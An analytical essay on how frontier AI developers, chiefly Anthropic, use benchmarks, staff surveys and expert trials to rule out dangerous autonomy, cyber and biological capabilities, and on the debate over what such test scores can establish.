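In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that its saturated automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". The statement concerns the automation of AI research, where the next threshold is the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It doesn't refer to biology, though readers could easily take it as a judgment on all dangerous-capability testing.

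For that threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first said that Opus 4.6 already could replace such a researcher or probably could within three months, given better software around it. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had either had an easier standard in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) confirms that the survey was the primary basis for the finding. The corrections may all have been fair, but Anthropic surveyed its own staff and followed up only with those who had said the model was at or near the threshold.

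Anthropic similarly admits that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests, so they could no longer track progress. But the model scored 66% on CyberGym with one attempt per task, which isn't saturation in the ordinary sense, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 83.6%. Still, Anthropic's staff had seen signs in internal testing of abilities they had expected only from later models, and the benchmarks didn't capture them.

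In biology, the automated tests had lost much of their value for ruling out the next level, though Anthropic did not put it that way. That level covers substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. In May 2025, models were clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks. Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all six. It also beat the human experts on BioMysteryBench and scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions. Biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on part of that set.

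What remained was a written trial with experts and the opinions of specialists. Participants with Opus 4.6 wrote virology protocols that contained 6.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic would have considered the model too capable to rule out only at 1.8 or fewer. The comparison with earlier models is messy:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 50% | 8.4 |
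| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 61% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 52% | 6.6 |

Both measures improve with the number of days allowed, so the figures may reflect time as much as the models. They can't establish that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. The results are far enough above 1.8 for the finding to hold despite this, but it covers only written protocols. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model found it useful for speed and breadth, but overconfident and poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic says this rule-out was less clear than it would like.

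*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, agrees with the decision to release the model but argues that the process behind it is breaking down. The record supports much of that. A threshold set in advance is most useful when people would rather not act on it, and employee surveys and expert panels leave more room for interpretation than a score does.

Anthropic's later policy, from February 2026, puts less emphasis on such yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary, Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1. It had saturated many of the concrete tests, so the wider conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls.

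In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low with the safeguards in place, partly because it found that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Benchmarks suit such comparisons better than they suit absolute thresholds, because a developer can see that a new model is no stronger than one it has already assessed without knowing what score indicates danger. The comparison works only while the tests can still distinguish the two models, and any error in the first assessment carries over to the second.

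### What a low score and a high score can establish

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is good evidence of little added risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that 98% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones pass a knowledge test. A model that fails has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, while one that passes has a 13% chance, only slightly above the 10% chance before the test.

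The same arithmetic shows why a test is of little use as a warning once it saturates and nearly every new model passes. If 97% of harmless models pass, a pass leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. A failure lowers it only to 7%, because harmless models rarely fail either.

Low scores have also become less reassuring because models can look up information they lack. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did badly on closed-book questions but could use the missing information when given it. A developer that wants to rule out danger from an agent with web search has to test it with web search. Anthropic did so for its knowledge tests on Opus 4, though not for its LAB-Bench questions. Low scores caused by refusals are also less reassuring, because the model may still know the answers.

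High scores are perhaps more useful than "highly ambiguous" suggests. Ho and Berg themselves give extra weight to the virology test because it is difficult and tests practical knowledge, and they consider Anthropic's ASL-3 decision largely justified. A high score removes a reason to be confident that a model is safe, though it doesn't prove the model is dangerous. Losing that reason can be enough to justify safeguards when failing to spot a dangerous model would do great harm.

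Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical, though their evidence was equally uncertain. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, they reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack, and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern. One study had no comparison group with internet access. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit, and the fourth reported a minor benefit without giving its sample size. One company, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four.

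Peppin and colleagues also object to treating access to information as a good measure of the danger. An attacker has to make the material, test it and release it, which takes skills, equipment and supplies. They want researchers to study the whole process instead of measuring only a model's biological knowledge. The later laboratory trial supports this view, because models that did very well on virology questions did not clearly help people finish the laboratory work.

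Peppin and colleagues' reading of the evidence on planning has held up less well. The studies they reviewed used models from 2024 or earlier, and small trials without a significant result don't rule out an effect. In the 2026 computer-based trial, novices were about four times as accurate with models as without them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues ask whether the evidence establishes a risk, while Ho and Berg ask whether it excludes one, so the same results can lead to opposite policies.

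SecureBio, which builds some of these benchmarks, accepts most of the criticism but still defends them because they can be ready for every new model, while laboratory trials can't. It ranks evidence in four tiers: theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other computer-based tests, laboratory trials, and actual incidents. It lists many weaknesses in the second tier. Developers may game a test once decisions depend on it, poor elicitation hides what a model can do, and leaked answers inflate scores. Real-world usefulness may also jump when a score rises only a little.

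SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large trial costs millions. However, LAB-Bench cost more than the trial with 153 novices. Benchmarks save money mainly through reuse, because running an existing one on another model costs a fraction of what it cost to build.

SecureBio's most promising idea is to use a few laboratory trials to find out which benchmark results predict real help, much as vaccine researchers look for a blood measurement that predicts protection. If a model misled participants about a method, researchers could check whether it also failed questions about that method, and whether newer models still fail them. Rodriguez and colleagues have begun this work by showing that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants. But predicting the size of the benefit would require several trials with different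 results, and the only large trial so far showed no clear effect. Until there are more trials, nobody can convert a benchmark score into an estimate of added risk.

Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes on AI and biological risk, thinks that if each round of tests is only a little harder than the last, models may pass every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. He proposes starting with a test that would convince them and working backwards. In his example, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with a model's help and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. Experts could take over the most dangerous steps.

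Such a trial would come closer to a rule-in test than anything developers have published, and agreeing beforehand on which result would trigger action would satisfy the first requirement of a warning. It would also be slow and costly. With 153 participants, as in the 2025 trial, the payments alone would come to about $7.7 million. Righetti acknowledges that the threshold would be hard to choose, and asks whether a success rate of 5% would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.
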